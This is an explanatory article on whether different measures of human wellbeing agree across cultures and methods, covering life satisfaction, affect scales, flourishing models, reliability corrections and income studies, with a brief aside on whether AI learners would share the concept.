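# Do Measures of Human Wellbeing Agree? Evidence Across Cultures and Methods, and What It Implies for Other Learners

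## What wellbeing measures try to capture, and why their agreement matters

Wellbeing, or welfare, is what is ultimately good for a person, for that person's own sake. It includes health, but philosophers use the word more broadly to mean how well a life is going for the person who lives it. Psychologists, economists and government statisticians try to measure this, mostly with questionnaires. The OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich democracies, reports in its guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing that by 2023 nearly 90% of its members measured life satisfaction in national household surveys.

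Some researchers measure wellbeing by asking about life satisfaction, which is a person's own judgement of how good their life is as a whole. Others ask about pleasant and unpleasant feelings, or about purpose and relationships, or assess what people are able to do and be. These measures are based on different ideas of what makes a life go well. They may still agree, and how closely they do is an empirical question.

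Wellbeing is what is good for someone, as distinct from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Wellbeing can also be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all.

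The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness distinguishes two uses of the word, one for wellbeing itself and one for a state of mind, comparable to depression or tranquillity. A survey can record the state of mind, but whether that state is what is ultimately good for people is a philosophical question. "Subjective wellbeing", the term most psychologists prefer, covers life satisfaction, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. The OECD adds a sense that one's life is worthwhile, and treats subjective wellbeing as one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and social connections.

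### Five accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups: hedonism, desire theories and lists of objective goods. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) instead distinguishes five types of wellbeing and measures all five in the same people.

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter in themselves. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, judged the value of a pleasure by its length and intensity. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was happening. Many people would refuse to use the machine, and if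 they are right, something besides feeling matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism on this case alone. Hedonists can reply that people tend to end up with more pleasure when they care about real achievement and do not chase pleasure directly.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner connected wellbeing with life satisfaction, and *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) notes that he meant this as a rival to both hedonism and desire theories. On this account, each person judges their own life. But Margolis and colleagues cite Daniel Haybron's argument that someone with low expectations, or unusual gratitude or fortitude, might feel entirely satisfied with a life that is going badly by other standards.

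Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. What they want must actually happen, so the experience machine can't help someone who wants to write a great novel. Economists adopted this account because people's choices reveal their preferences, whereas one person's pleasure is hard to compare with another's. But fulfilling some desires seems to do people no good. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, with a free and endless supply. An addict would have a desire fulfilled every day and seems no better off for it. Desire theorists can answer that desires about the shape of one's whole life count for more, or that only informed desires count. The first answer brings the account very close to life satisfaction, and whether the two differ is disputed.

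The remaining accounts list goods that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for living well, covers developing one's abilities, having purpose and good relationships, and acting well. Some of its defenders say these things benefit people because they perfect human nature. More worldly lists include wealth, beauty, fame, career success, long life and children; Margolis and colleagues find such lists in Homer, ancient Chinese Yangism and popular culture. Critics call list theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who get nothing out of it. Some philosophers partly accept this criticism and hold that friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if the person also enjoys or wants it.

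The accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person's wellbeing. Margolis and colleagues imagine a self-flagellating monk who is completely satisfied with an unpleasant and outwardly unproductive life. They also imagine a creative genius whom everyone loves but who is painfully dissatisfied because she falls far short of what she thinks she could do.

| Account | The monk's life | The genius's life |
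|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling | Bad: much of it hurts | Bad, if the dissatisfaction fills her days |
| Life satisfaction | Very good | Bad |
| Fulfilled desires | Good, if austerity is what he wants | Mixed: much success, but not the goal she cares about most |
| Eudaimonia | Poor in creative work, perhaps rich in virtue | Very good |
| Other lists of goods | Bad: no wealth, status or children | Good, at least in fame |

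We might judge the monk's wellbeing differently if we learned that he entered the monastery as a small orphan and cannot picture life outside it as a cook or a gardener. He wants to stay and gets what he wants, but life outside might have been better for him.

The same difficulty arises with real lives. Norman Malcolm described the life of his friend Ludwig Wittgenstein as "fiercely unhappy", but Wittgenstein's last words were that it had been wonderful. Manhire discusses attempts to resolve this puzzle in *'Tell them I've had a wonderful life'*. Ronald Hall retranslates the words as an expression of wonder at reality, and Beth Savickey objects that this understates the importance of Wittgenstein's friendships. For anyone who counts friendship as part of wellbeing, it is not very puzzling that an unhappy man could call his life wonderful.

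If such people are rare, a survey researcher can choose almost any measure and reach much the same conclusions, but if they are common, the choice of measure determines who counts as badly off and which policies look successful. Margolis and colleagues write that "to endorse a measure of well-being is to take a philosophical stand". How much it matters in practice if that stand is wrong depends on how often the measures disagree, which takes a few statistical tools to find out.

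### Scales, reliability and correlation

Nobody can observe life satisfaction directly, so researchers show people several statements, such as "I like how my life is going", ask them to rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and average the ratings. A set of statements or questions used this way is called a scale. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) recommends several questions over one because each question has its own quirks, and asking several lets researchers separate those quirks from what the questions have in common.

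Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it under identical conditions. It normally runs from 0 to 1. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, a paper on scores computed from machine-learning models, define it as the share of the variation between scores that would reappear in a fresh measurement. With a reliability of 0.85, 85% of the variation between people's scores would reappear and 15% is noise. Researchers estimate reliability by giving the scale to the same people again some weeks later, or by checking how closely the answers to its questions correlate on one occasion. According to Boateng and colleagues, researchers have often accepted 0.70 as enough, though higher values are better. Adding equally good questions raises reliability. If one question has a reliability of 0.50, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.83. A reliable scale can still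 measure the wrong thing, just as a consistent bathroom scale can always read three kilos too heavy.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they do so perfectly, at 0 there is no such tendency, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. Correlation depends only on people's relative positions within each set, so if everyone scored two points higher on one scale than on the other, it would still be 1.

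Noise makes two measures look less alike than they are. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, give an example from laboratory tests of mental control. The true scores of 200 hypothetical people on two tasks correlate at 0.78; once the researchers add a typical amount of noise, the correlation drops to 0.33. Charles Spearman, an early psychologist of mental testing, published the standard remedy in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

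corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose that life satisfaction and fulfilled desires correlate at 0.70. Margolis and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.93 for their life-satisfaction scale and 0.85 for their measure of fulfilled desires. To correct the correlation for measurement noise, we divide it by the square root of 0.93 × 0.85, which is 0.889, and get 0.79. A correlation compares how far two scores move together with how widely each of them spreads. Independent noise widens the spread but adds nothing to the joint movement, so it multiplies the correlation by 0.889, and dividing by 0.889 reverses this.

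A corrected correlation near 1 would mean that, without noise, the two measures would rank people in nearly the same order. At 0.79, the rankings still differ. If both sets of true scores follow a bell curve, about one person in five is above the middle on one measure and below it on the other, though usually in a milder way than the monk or the genius.

The corrected correlation depends on which reliability figure is used. When Margolis and colleagues gave their measure of fulfilled desires to the same people again after two weeks, the scores correlated at 0.78. Using 0.78 instead of 0.85 raises the corrected correlation from 0.79 to 0.82. Low reliabilities cause much larger errors, because the formula then divides by a small and uncertain number. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of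 them exceeded 1, the maximum possible correlation. Wellbeing scales with reliabilities around 0.8 or 0.9 mostly avoid this problem.

Spearman's formula for correcting the correlation between two measures is sound only if their errors are independent. If a person fills in both questionnaires on the same cheerful morning, or habitually picks high numbers, both scores go up for reasons unrelated to what the questions are about. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction pushes it higher. Shared-method error is agreement that comes from how researchers took two measures, not from what they measured.

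To analyse the correlations between many questions at once, researchers can infer a factor, an unobserved variable, from the way the answers rise and fall together. A question's loading measures how strongly it is tied to the factor. On the standardised scale, a question with a loading of 0.30 shares only 9% of its variation with the factor, and Boateng and colleagues relay the common advice to keep only questions that load at 0.40 or above. A single strong factor means that the answers move together, but they may still concern different things, just as arm length and leg length are different things that would load on one factor in any crowd.

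### Three kinds of agreement

People who say that wellbeing measures agree may be referring to different findings, and they often cite evidence for one as if it settled another.

Two measures may agree in the sense that the same people score high on both. A correlation shows this, and it is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) placed agreement on a continuum. Agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity, meaning that the measures capture what researchers intended. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of four different traits (courtesy, honesty, poise and drive) correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. When the researchers measured the same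 traits with a word-association test, the ratings of each trait correlated with the test of that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The high correlations among the ratings came largely from their shared method. Two wellbeing questionnaires completed in one sitting also share a method, so a correlation between them is more like those among the classmates' ratings than those between ratings and tests.

Agreement can also mean that the same questions group together in every country. To test this, researchers check whether each country shows the same factors, with the same questions attached to them, and then whether the loadings are the same size. Measurement invariance means that a question is related to the underlying factor in the same way in every group. Without some degree of it, a difference between two countries' average scores might be a difference in how people understood the questions.

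The most ambitious claim is that people in different cultures have the same idea of a good life. To test it, researchers have to ask people what a good life consists of, instead of using questions that others wrote.

Any of these can hold without the others. Imagine a society in which money buys both comfort and honour. The same people would score high on measures of pleasant feeling and of social standing, even if half the population thought comfort worthless and the other half despised honour. A questionnaire written in one country may show the same factors in forty others and still omit what many people there value most, because the factors depend only on the questions included. Conversely, everyone might agree that a good life needs both friendship and achievement, but live in a place where achievement leaves no time for friends. The two goods would then correlate negatively.

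Agreement between measures has also prompted an argument about other learners, meaning any human or artificial system that forms concepts from data. If researchers who start from feelings, judgements or abilities keep arriving at much the same concept of wellbeing, other learners might arrive at it too, either because the structure of the world favours it or, more modestly, because they learn from similar data under similar pressures. An AI system trained on what people have written and chosen might come to care about people. It would then matter whether its concept of their wellbeing matched ours in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, since the two could differ as pleasant feeling and life satisfaction do for the monk.

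## Life satisfaction and the balance of feelings

The largest surveys of wellbeing mostly record how people judge their lives and how they have been feeling. People who feel better tend to rate their lives higher, but the agreement is only moderate. Even after researchers correct for measurement error, feelings account for a third to a half of the differences in life ratings. Income is also more closely related to life ratings than to feelings.

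### The main questionnaires

The psychologist Hadley Cantril designed one of the oldest questions still in wide use. Respondents picture a ladder numbered from 0 to 10 and say which step they stand on now. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) describes the version that the polling company Gallup uses, in which the bottom step is the worst life the respondent could have and the top step is the best. Respondents decide for themselves what the best life would be, so people with very different ideals can both answer 9. Americans averaged 6.76 in 2008 and 2009.

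The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its reliability is usually good. In *A Cross-Cultural Evaluation of Diener's Tripartite Model of Subjective Well-Being*, Jovanović, Rudnev and colleagues report reliability between 0.79 and 0.91 in sixteen of seventeen student samples. It was only 0.53 in the remaining sample, students in India who answered in Hindi.

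Other scales measure feelings but not the overall judgement of life. Norman Bradburn's 1969 affect balance scale has ten yes-or-no questions about the past few weeks. Five are about pleasant feelings, such as pride at a compliment, and five are about unpleasant ones, such as loneliness or boredom. The score is the number of pleasant feelings a person reports minus the number of unpleasant ones, so it runs from −5 to 5.

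Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish a passing mood from a miserable month, and most later scales use graded answers. On the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), from 1988, people rate how strongly they feel states such as "enthusiastic", "inspired", "jittery" and "irritable". Jovanović and colleagues relay two common criticisms. One is that most of the words describe excited or agitated states, which may suit Western countries better than East Asian ones, where people value calmer feelings. The other is that the scale omits happiness and sadness, the feelings people mention most readily.

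Diener and colleagues published an alternative in 2010, the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE). It lists six words for pleasant feelings and six for unpleasant ones, including general words such as "good" and "bad". People report how often they had each feeling over the past four weeks, from 1 (very rarely or never) to 5 (very often or always).

All of these scales depend on memory. Researchers can avoid most of that problem with experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel right then, but this takes much more effort than a survey. The OECD reports that its members have largely settled on one standard question about life satisfaction but still measure feelings in different ways.

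### Scoring one respondent

Imagine a junior hospital doctor who has the job, the partner and the city she wanted, and who has just finished a month of night shifts. She puts herself on step 8 of Cantril's ladder. Her answers on the Satisfaction With Life Scale are also high:

| Statement | Her rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| In most ways my life is close to my ideal | 6 |
| The conditions of my life are excellent | 5 |
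| I am satisfied with my life | 6 |
| So far I have gotten the important things I want in life | 7 |
| If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing | 6 |

Her total is 30 out of 35, or an average of 6 out of 7. Her answers to the twelve words of the SPANE are much less cheerful:

| Pleasant feeling | How often (1 to 5) | Unpleasant feeling | How often (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | Negative | 3 |
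| Good | 3 | Bad | 3 |
| Pleasant | 2 | Unpleasant | 4 |
| Happy | 3 | Sad | 3 |
| Joyful | 2 | Afraid | 4 |
| Contented | 3 | Angry | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **Total** | **20** |

Her affect balance is 16 − 20 = −4, on a scale from −24 to 24. On Bradburn's scale she might report two of the pleasant feelings and three of the unpleasant ones, for a score of −1.

A researcher who recorded only life satisfaction would conclude that the doctor is doing very well, while one who recorded only feelings would conclude that she is doing rather badly. Part of the gap arises because the SPANE covers four weeks and the other scale covers her life so far. If that were the whole explanation, recording her feelings for several years would make the two results agree. But she may also judge her life by things that do little for her mood, such as having become a doctor, in which case a longer record would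 not close the gap.

### Why pleasant and unpleasant feelings have separate scores

These measures usually follow Diener's three-part model of subjective wellbeing, from 1984. According to *The Unity of Well-Being* (Kaufman, Horton and colleagues, 2022), Diener proposed to let each person evaluate their own life because philosophers had not agreed on what a good life is, and he expected ordinary people to differ as well. He separated life satisfaction, which is a judgement, from feelings, which he divided into pleasant and unpleasant. He later added satisfaction with particular areas of life, such as family, health and work.

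Pleasant and unpleasant feelings are scored separately because they are only partly opposed. If they were complete opposites, the correlation between them would be close to −1 without measurement noise. Jovanović and colleagues put it at −0.57 on average, after removing noise. Over a month, a person can have many good hours and many bad ones, or few of either. Someone who answers 4 to all twelve words of the SPANE has the same balance, 0, as someone who answers 2 to all of them, even though the first person had both kinds of feeling much more often.

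Pleasant and unpleasant feelings are also associated with different circumstances. Among the Americans Kahneman and Deaton studied, those who called religion an important part of their daily life reported more enjoyment, happiness and laughter than otherwise similar people, but no less worry or sadness. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) analysed a survey of 30,144 people in China and found that people with higher absolute or relative income reported less negative emotion. Only higher relative income, meaning having more than other people nearby, was associated with more positive emotion.

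How separate positive and negative feelings appear depends partly on the words a questionnaire uses. Kaufman and colleagues note that positive and negative scores on the PANAS tend to be uncorrelated. This is not very surprising, because the PANAS uses words such as "inspired" and "jittery", which are not opposites. The SPANE includes four pairs of near-opposites, such as "happy" and "sad", and its positive and negative scores correlate more strongly. Hedonists still need a way to combine the two scores into a judgment of how well a life is going. The simplest is affect balance, which is the positive score minus the negative score. Researchers who keep both scores can still calculate it later.

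### One factor or three

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether the three parts relate to one another in the same way across countries. They collected answers to the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the SPANE from 8,860 undergraduates aged 18 to 29 in sixteen countries: six in Europe (Greece, Italy, Poland, Romania, Serbia and Slovenia), five in South and East Asia (China, India, Indonesia, Japan and the Philippines), and Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Mexico and the United States. India had two samples, one in English and one in Hindi.

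In the simplest three-factor model, each question loads only on its own factor, so "joyful" loads only on pleasant feeling and "sad" only on unpleasant feeling. But answers often reflect more than one factor. Someone who reports how often she felt contented, for example, may partly be thinking about how her life is going. If researchers fix the loading of "contented" on life satisfaction at zero, the model overestimates the correlation between pleasant feeling and life satisfaction to account for this overlap. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also fitted a model with small cross-loadings, which are loadings of a question on factors other than its own.

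This model had the best fit in most countries. Within the separate samples, 96% of the loadings of questions on their own factors were above 0.40, and only one of 578 cross-loadings was. The correlations between factors fell by just 0.04 on average compared with the simpler model, so forced zeros had not created much of the agreement. Because factors exclude random noise, their correlations are comparable to corrected correlations. Leaving out India, they were as follows:

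| Pair | Average | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling and life satisfaction | 0.58 | 0.29 (Turkey) | 0.69 (Italy and South Africa) |
| Unpleasant feeling and life satisfaction | −0.42 | −0.13 (Turkey) | −0.59 (Slovenia) |
| Pleasant and unpleasant feeling | −0.57 | −0.31 (Japan) | −0.78 (Greece) |

Most countries were close to the averages. In India, however, unpleasant feeling had no significant correlation with pleasant feeling or life satisfaction. The low reliability of the Hindi answers cannot fully explain this, because the English-language sample showed the same pattern with a reliable scale. Indian students may experience good and bad feelings more independently than students elsewhere. Alternatively, some may choose high numbers for every word, which would raise both scores and cancel out a negative correlation. A model with an extra factor for such habits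 fit the English-language sample somewhat better. China, Indonesia and the Philippines resembled the majority, so India's result does not reflect a general difference between East and West.

The stable pattern of correlations is fairly good evidence that the three parts are related but distinct in many places, although the samples consisted only of students. The pattern does not by itself show that average scores are comparable between countries.

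Kaufman and colleagues came to a different conclusion, using 24 questions that 2,000 American adults had answered online. The sample closely matched the national population in age, sex, race and income. The questions covered five things: life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular areas of life, general happiness, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. An initial analysis found five correlated factors. The researchers then fitted a bifactor model, in which each question loads on a general factor and also on one group factor that it shares with similar questions:

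answer = general loading × general factor + group loading × group factor + remainder

The general and group factors are uncorrelated, so squaring a question's loading on each factor gives the share of variation in answers that the factor accounts for. "I am satisfied with my life" had a general loading of 0.78 and a group loading of 0.41. The general factor therefore accounted for about 61% of the variation in answers, the group factor specific to the life-satisfaction questions accounted for 17%, and neither accounted for the remaining 22%. For the question about often feeling lonely, the general factor accounted for only 28%.

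The general factor accounted for 67% of the variation that the 24 questions had in common and 83% of the variation in total scores. After the researchers removed it, little reliable variation remained in the separate parts, from 13% for pleasant feelings to 34% for unpleasant ones. They concluded that the questions measure essentially one thing and can be combined into a single score.

The choice of questions made that result more likely. Seventeen of the 24 concern satisfaction or general happiness. The dataset had no proper scale of feelings, so Kaufman and colleagues took the other seven from personality questionnaires, with phrases such as "Radiate joy". When people describe what they are generally like, they are probably closer to judging their lives than when they report last month's feelings. The question about whether people consider themselves happy had the highest loading on the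 general factor, 0.86, while the seven questions about feelings had loadings between 0.50 and 0.61. The general factor may be mostly a person's overall judgement of themselves and their life.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried the standard bifactor model, which worked without obvious problems in only two of their seventeen samples, Slovenia and the Philippines. In nine others, the variation left over for pleasant feeling was negative or indistinguishable from zero. Variation cannot be negative, so such a result suggests that the model does not suit the data. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that whether a general factor appears depends on which measures researchers include.

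Even a good fit would not show that a single cause lies behind the answers. Bifactor models are flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. More fundamentally, a single factor can fit the correlations even when no cause affects all the measures. Suppose that money, friendship and health vary independently. Money and friendship raise life satisfaction, friendship and health raise pleasant feeling, and money and health reduce unpleasant feeling, all by equal amounts. Each pair of measures then shares one of its two causes, so every correlation is 0.5 in size, positive or negative, which is not far from the averages in the table above. A single factor with loadings of about 0.71 in size reproduces all three correlations exactly, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, but nothing in the example affects all three measures.

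A general factor can still be a useful summary, for instance for finding people who are doing badly in most respects. To learn whether the parts are interchangeable, researchers have to compare them with something outside the questionnaire. If measures of life satisfaction and feelings captured the same quantity, any circumstance that correlates with one should correlate about equally with the other, apart from noise. Economists and psychologists have made this comparison most thoroughly with income.

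### Income, life evaluation and daily feeling

Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Respondents placed themselves on Cantril's ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress and anger the day before. The correlations between the ladder and the measures of feeling were all below 0.31 in size.

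The researchers compared income on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as the same increase, because an extra $100 a month matters much less to an executive than to someone on the minimum wage. Ladder ratings rose steadily with log income across the whole income range. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. The average ladder rating was 0.23 steps higher in households with incomes above $120,000 than in those with $90,000 to $120,000, while positive feeling was almost the same.

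The effects of other circumstances also differed greatly between the two kinds of measure. The table gives each estimated effect as a multiple of the effect of a high income, which here means an income roughly four times as large. Positive numbers indicate a benefit to the person, so in the last column they mean less worry and sadness.

| Circumstance | Ladder rating | Pleasant feeling | Worry and sadness |
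|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Religion important | 0.35 | 1.16 | −0.02 |
| Caring for an adult | −0.25 | −0.49 | −1.02 |
| Headache | −0.78 | −4.45 | −3.41 |
| Day spent alone | −0.75 | −7.13 | −2.10 |

People with a college degree tend to place themselves higher on the ladder, but having a degree is almost unrelated to how people felt the previous day. Headaches are several times more strongly related to feelings than income is, though less strongly related to ladder scores. Kahneman and Deaton point out that the questions about headaches, being alone and feelings all concerned the previous day, which may exaggerate the contrast. This shared timing does not explain the result for college degrees.

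Killingsworth (2021) challenged the famous $75,000 plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*. He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them at random moments with the question "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average feeling rose with log income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

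Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had caused the plateau. In the studies that found a plateau, even the poorest group gave the highest possible level of positive feeling in more than 70% of responses, and the richer groups did so in well above 80%. People who answer yes to every question cannot report feeling any better. On Killingsworth's own scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the top. His participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes were distributed much like those in the US census.

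Even so, income in his data was more strongly correlated with life satisfaction (0.17) than with momentary feeling (0.09). Noise is unlikely to explain the gap. By Spearman's formula, it could shrink a correlation of 0.17 to 0.09 only if the measure of feeling were little more than a quarter as reliable as the life-satisfaction question. But each person's feeling score was an average of about 50 reports, which should make it more reliable than a single question.

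Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at the same rank of happiness in each income band, such as the person who is happier than 15% of the band. At that rank, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30% rank, the slope was nearly the same above $100,000 as below it, and among the happiest people it was steeper above $100,000. The plateau therefore appeared only among the unhappiest 15 to 20%. The researchers suggest that more money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

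They compare the old yes-or-no questions to a dementia test. Almost all healthy people pass such a test, so it can measure the severity of dementia but cannot rank healthy people by intelligence. Similarly, the Gallup questions measured degrees of unhappiness but could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy.

The effects of income on feelings are small throughout. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Life satisfaction seems to keep rising with wealth well beyond that. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports a later study by Killingsworth in which people worth millions or billions of dollars rated their satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 on average, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 a year. That result covers only judgements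 of life, so it cannot show whether the very rich also feel better from day to day.

Other researchers have found a similar gap between judgement and feeling, though its size varies with the scale used. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports that income has a strong relation to people's evaluations of their lives but a barely discernible one to the feelings they experience, on several scales of feeling. The gap may not exist when comparing the average incomes of countries. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used graded questions in 33 European countries and found that national income was related at least as closely to feelings as to life satisfaction. Among individuals, then, income does have a weaker link to feelings than to evaluations of life, although the sharp split at $75,000 was largely an artefact of the questions.

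### Whether life evaluations reduce to feelings

Income could be a special case. People may think of their bank balance when they rate their lives and otherwise go by how they feel. In *Beyond Hedonism* (2022), Schimmack tested the broader idea that feelings explain how people evaluate their lives. His earlier review of sixty years of research had estimated a corrected correlation of 0.7 between affect balance and life satisfaction, which means that feelings account for about half of the variation in life satisfaction (0.7² = 0.49). He also wanted to find out what explains the rest.

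His data came from a survey of more than 9,000 students in 48 countries, which Diener had organised. He measured life satisfaction with the first three statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale, because the last two work less well across cultures. He measured feelings with the items happy, cheerful, angry, sad and worried. The students also rated their satisfaction with 18 specific things, including themselves, their finances and their textbooks.

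If people judged their lives only by how they felt, satisfaction with friends or grades would affect life satisfaction only through feelings. Among students who were equally cheerful and equally worried, those with better grades would be no more satisfied with their lives than the rest. Schimmack compared students in this way within each region of the world.

He first separated the 18 ratings into a general tendency to report being satisfied with everything and a weighted average of what remained. Both predicted life satisfaction beyond what affect balance predicted in every region. The general tendency was a stronger predictor than affect balance, and so was the weighted average, except in Africa. Finances and social relationships contributed most consistently, but many areas of life each added a little. Together, all of these still left a considerable part of the variation in life satisfaction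 unexplained.

The general tendency is hard to interpret because Schimmack could not tell whether some people have a sunnier outlook on everything, which would be a real psychological difference, or just prefer high numbers. If it is only a habit of answering, we cannot learn anything from its success as a predictor about how people evaluate their lives. The weighted average is more informative because he had removed the general tendency from it, but his results may still overstate how well it predicts life satisfaction. He chose the weights to make the prediction as accurate as possible, and his five words for feelings cannot cover every feeling. A student who is bored by her courses or proud of her grades might report this only through her satisfaction with them.

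The multi-country study by Jovanović and colleagues allows a rough check on the figure of 0.7. If pleasant and unpleasant feelings count equally, their average correlations imply a correlation between life satisfaction and affect balance of

(0.58 + 0.42) / √(2 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.56

which is about a third of the variation instead of half. With a correlation of 0.56 to 0.7, and scores that follow bell curves, between one person in eight and one in six would be above the middle on life satisfaction and below it on affect balance, like the junior doctor. As many again would have the opposite pattern and feel better than most people while rating their lives lower.

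Hedonists can accept all of this and still hold that only feelings matter, because Schimmack tested how people evaluate their lives, and people may be wrong about how well their lives are going. But he finds it implausible that a correct theory of wellbeing would have no connection to people's own evaluations. Hedonists also have to explain why so many people give weight to things that, on the hedonist view, do them no good in themselves.

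## Flourishing, fulfilled desires and whether they are separate things

If friendship, learning and achievement are good for people in themselves, a questionnaire about satisfaction and mood may miss part of how well they are doing. Some psychologists have therefore written scales that ask about such things directly. Many of them say these scales measure flourishing, a broad state in which many parts of a person's life go well. Flourishing scales agree with the older measures more closely than one might expect. In some studies the correlation is so close to 1 that the researchers thought the newer scales added nothing. In others, including one that measured all five accounts of wellbeing in the same people, most correlations are between 0.5 and 0.8.

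### Ryff's six dimensions and PERMA

The American psychologist Carol Ryff published one of the first such scales in 1989. She reviewed what developmental, humanistic and clinical psychologists had written about living well and arrived at six dimensions. Psychologists usually treat her scales as a measure of eudaimonia. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth". Versions range from three to twenty statements per dimension.

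Some of Ryff's six dimensions correlate more strongly with life satisfaction than others. Díaz, Stavraki and colleagues (2015), in *The eudaimonic component of satisfaction with life and psychological well-being*, gave Ryff's scales and the Satisfaction With Life Scale to 400 people in Colombia. Gallagher, Lopez and Preacher (2009), in *The Hierarchical Structure of Well-Being*, gave 591 American students Ryff's scales and four questions about their general happiness. The correlations below are not corrected for measurement noise.

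| Dimension | What a high score means | With life satisfaction, Colombia | With general happiness, US students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceptance | A good opinion of oneself and one's past | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Environmental mastery | Managing one's life and surroundings well | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Purpose in life | Believing that one's life has a point | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Positive relations | Close and trusting relationships | 0.27 | 0.60 |
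| Personal growth | Continuing to develop as a person | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Autonomy | Making up one's own mind | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Self-acceptance has the highest correlation in both groups. This is not surprising, because one of its statements ends "I am pleased with how things have turned out", which is effectively a life-satisfaction question. Autonomy has the lowest correlation, and it is possible for someone to make all her own decisions and still dislike the results.

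Martin Seligman, one of the founders of positive psychology, proposed a five-part model called PERMA in his 2011 book *Flourish*. The parts are positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and Seligman holds that each is worth having for its own sake. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) quotes a comparison that he and his co-workers made with a car, whose driver needs a speedometer and a fuel gauge, not one dial for how the car is doing. The comparison assumes that the parts of wellbeing can vary separately, as a car's speed and fuel level can. Whether many people have plenty of meaning and very little positive emotion is an empirical question.

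### Correlations close to 1

Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2015), in *Different Types of Well-Being?*, compared Ryff's dimensions with subjective wellbeing in 7,617 adults from 109 countries. They inferred one factor from each set of answers, and the two factors correlated at 0.96. The correlation was above 0.90 in each of seven world regions.

Goodman and colleagues then did the same for PERMA, with 517 American adults recruited online. They measured subjective wellbeing with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, one question about happiness and three about unpleasant feelings. They measured each of the five parts of PERMA with three questions. The factor behind the three measures of subjective wellbeing correlated at 0.98 with the factor behind the five parts of PERMA. In The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*, one of the researchers writes that 0.98 suggests unity.

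Some of this agreement comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The question "Taking all things together, how happy would you say you are?" is hard to tell apart from questions about joy and contentment, and the answers correlated at 0.87 even without correction. But when Goodman and colleagues removed both the happiness question and the positive-emotion questions, the factors still correlated at 0.95.

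They also checked whether the two factors correlated differently with 24 strengths of character, such as kindness, curiosity and bravery, which participants had reported in a questionnaire. If PERMA measured something extra, some of these strengths should have correlated more strongly with it than with subjective wellbeing. Each strength's correlations with the two factors differed by only 0.02 on average. The largest gap was for self-regulation, which correlated at 0.08 with subjective wellbeing and 0.15 with PERMA.

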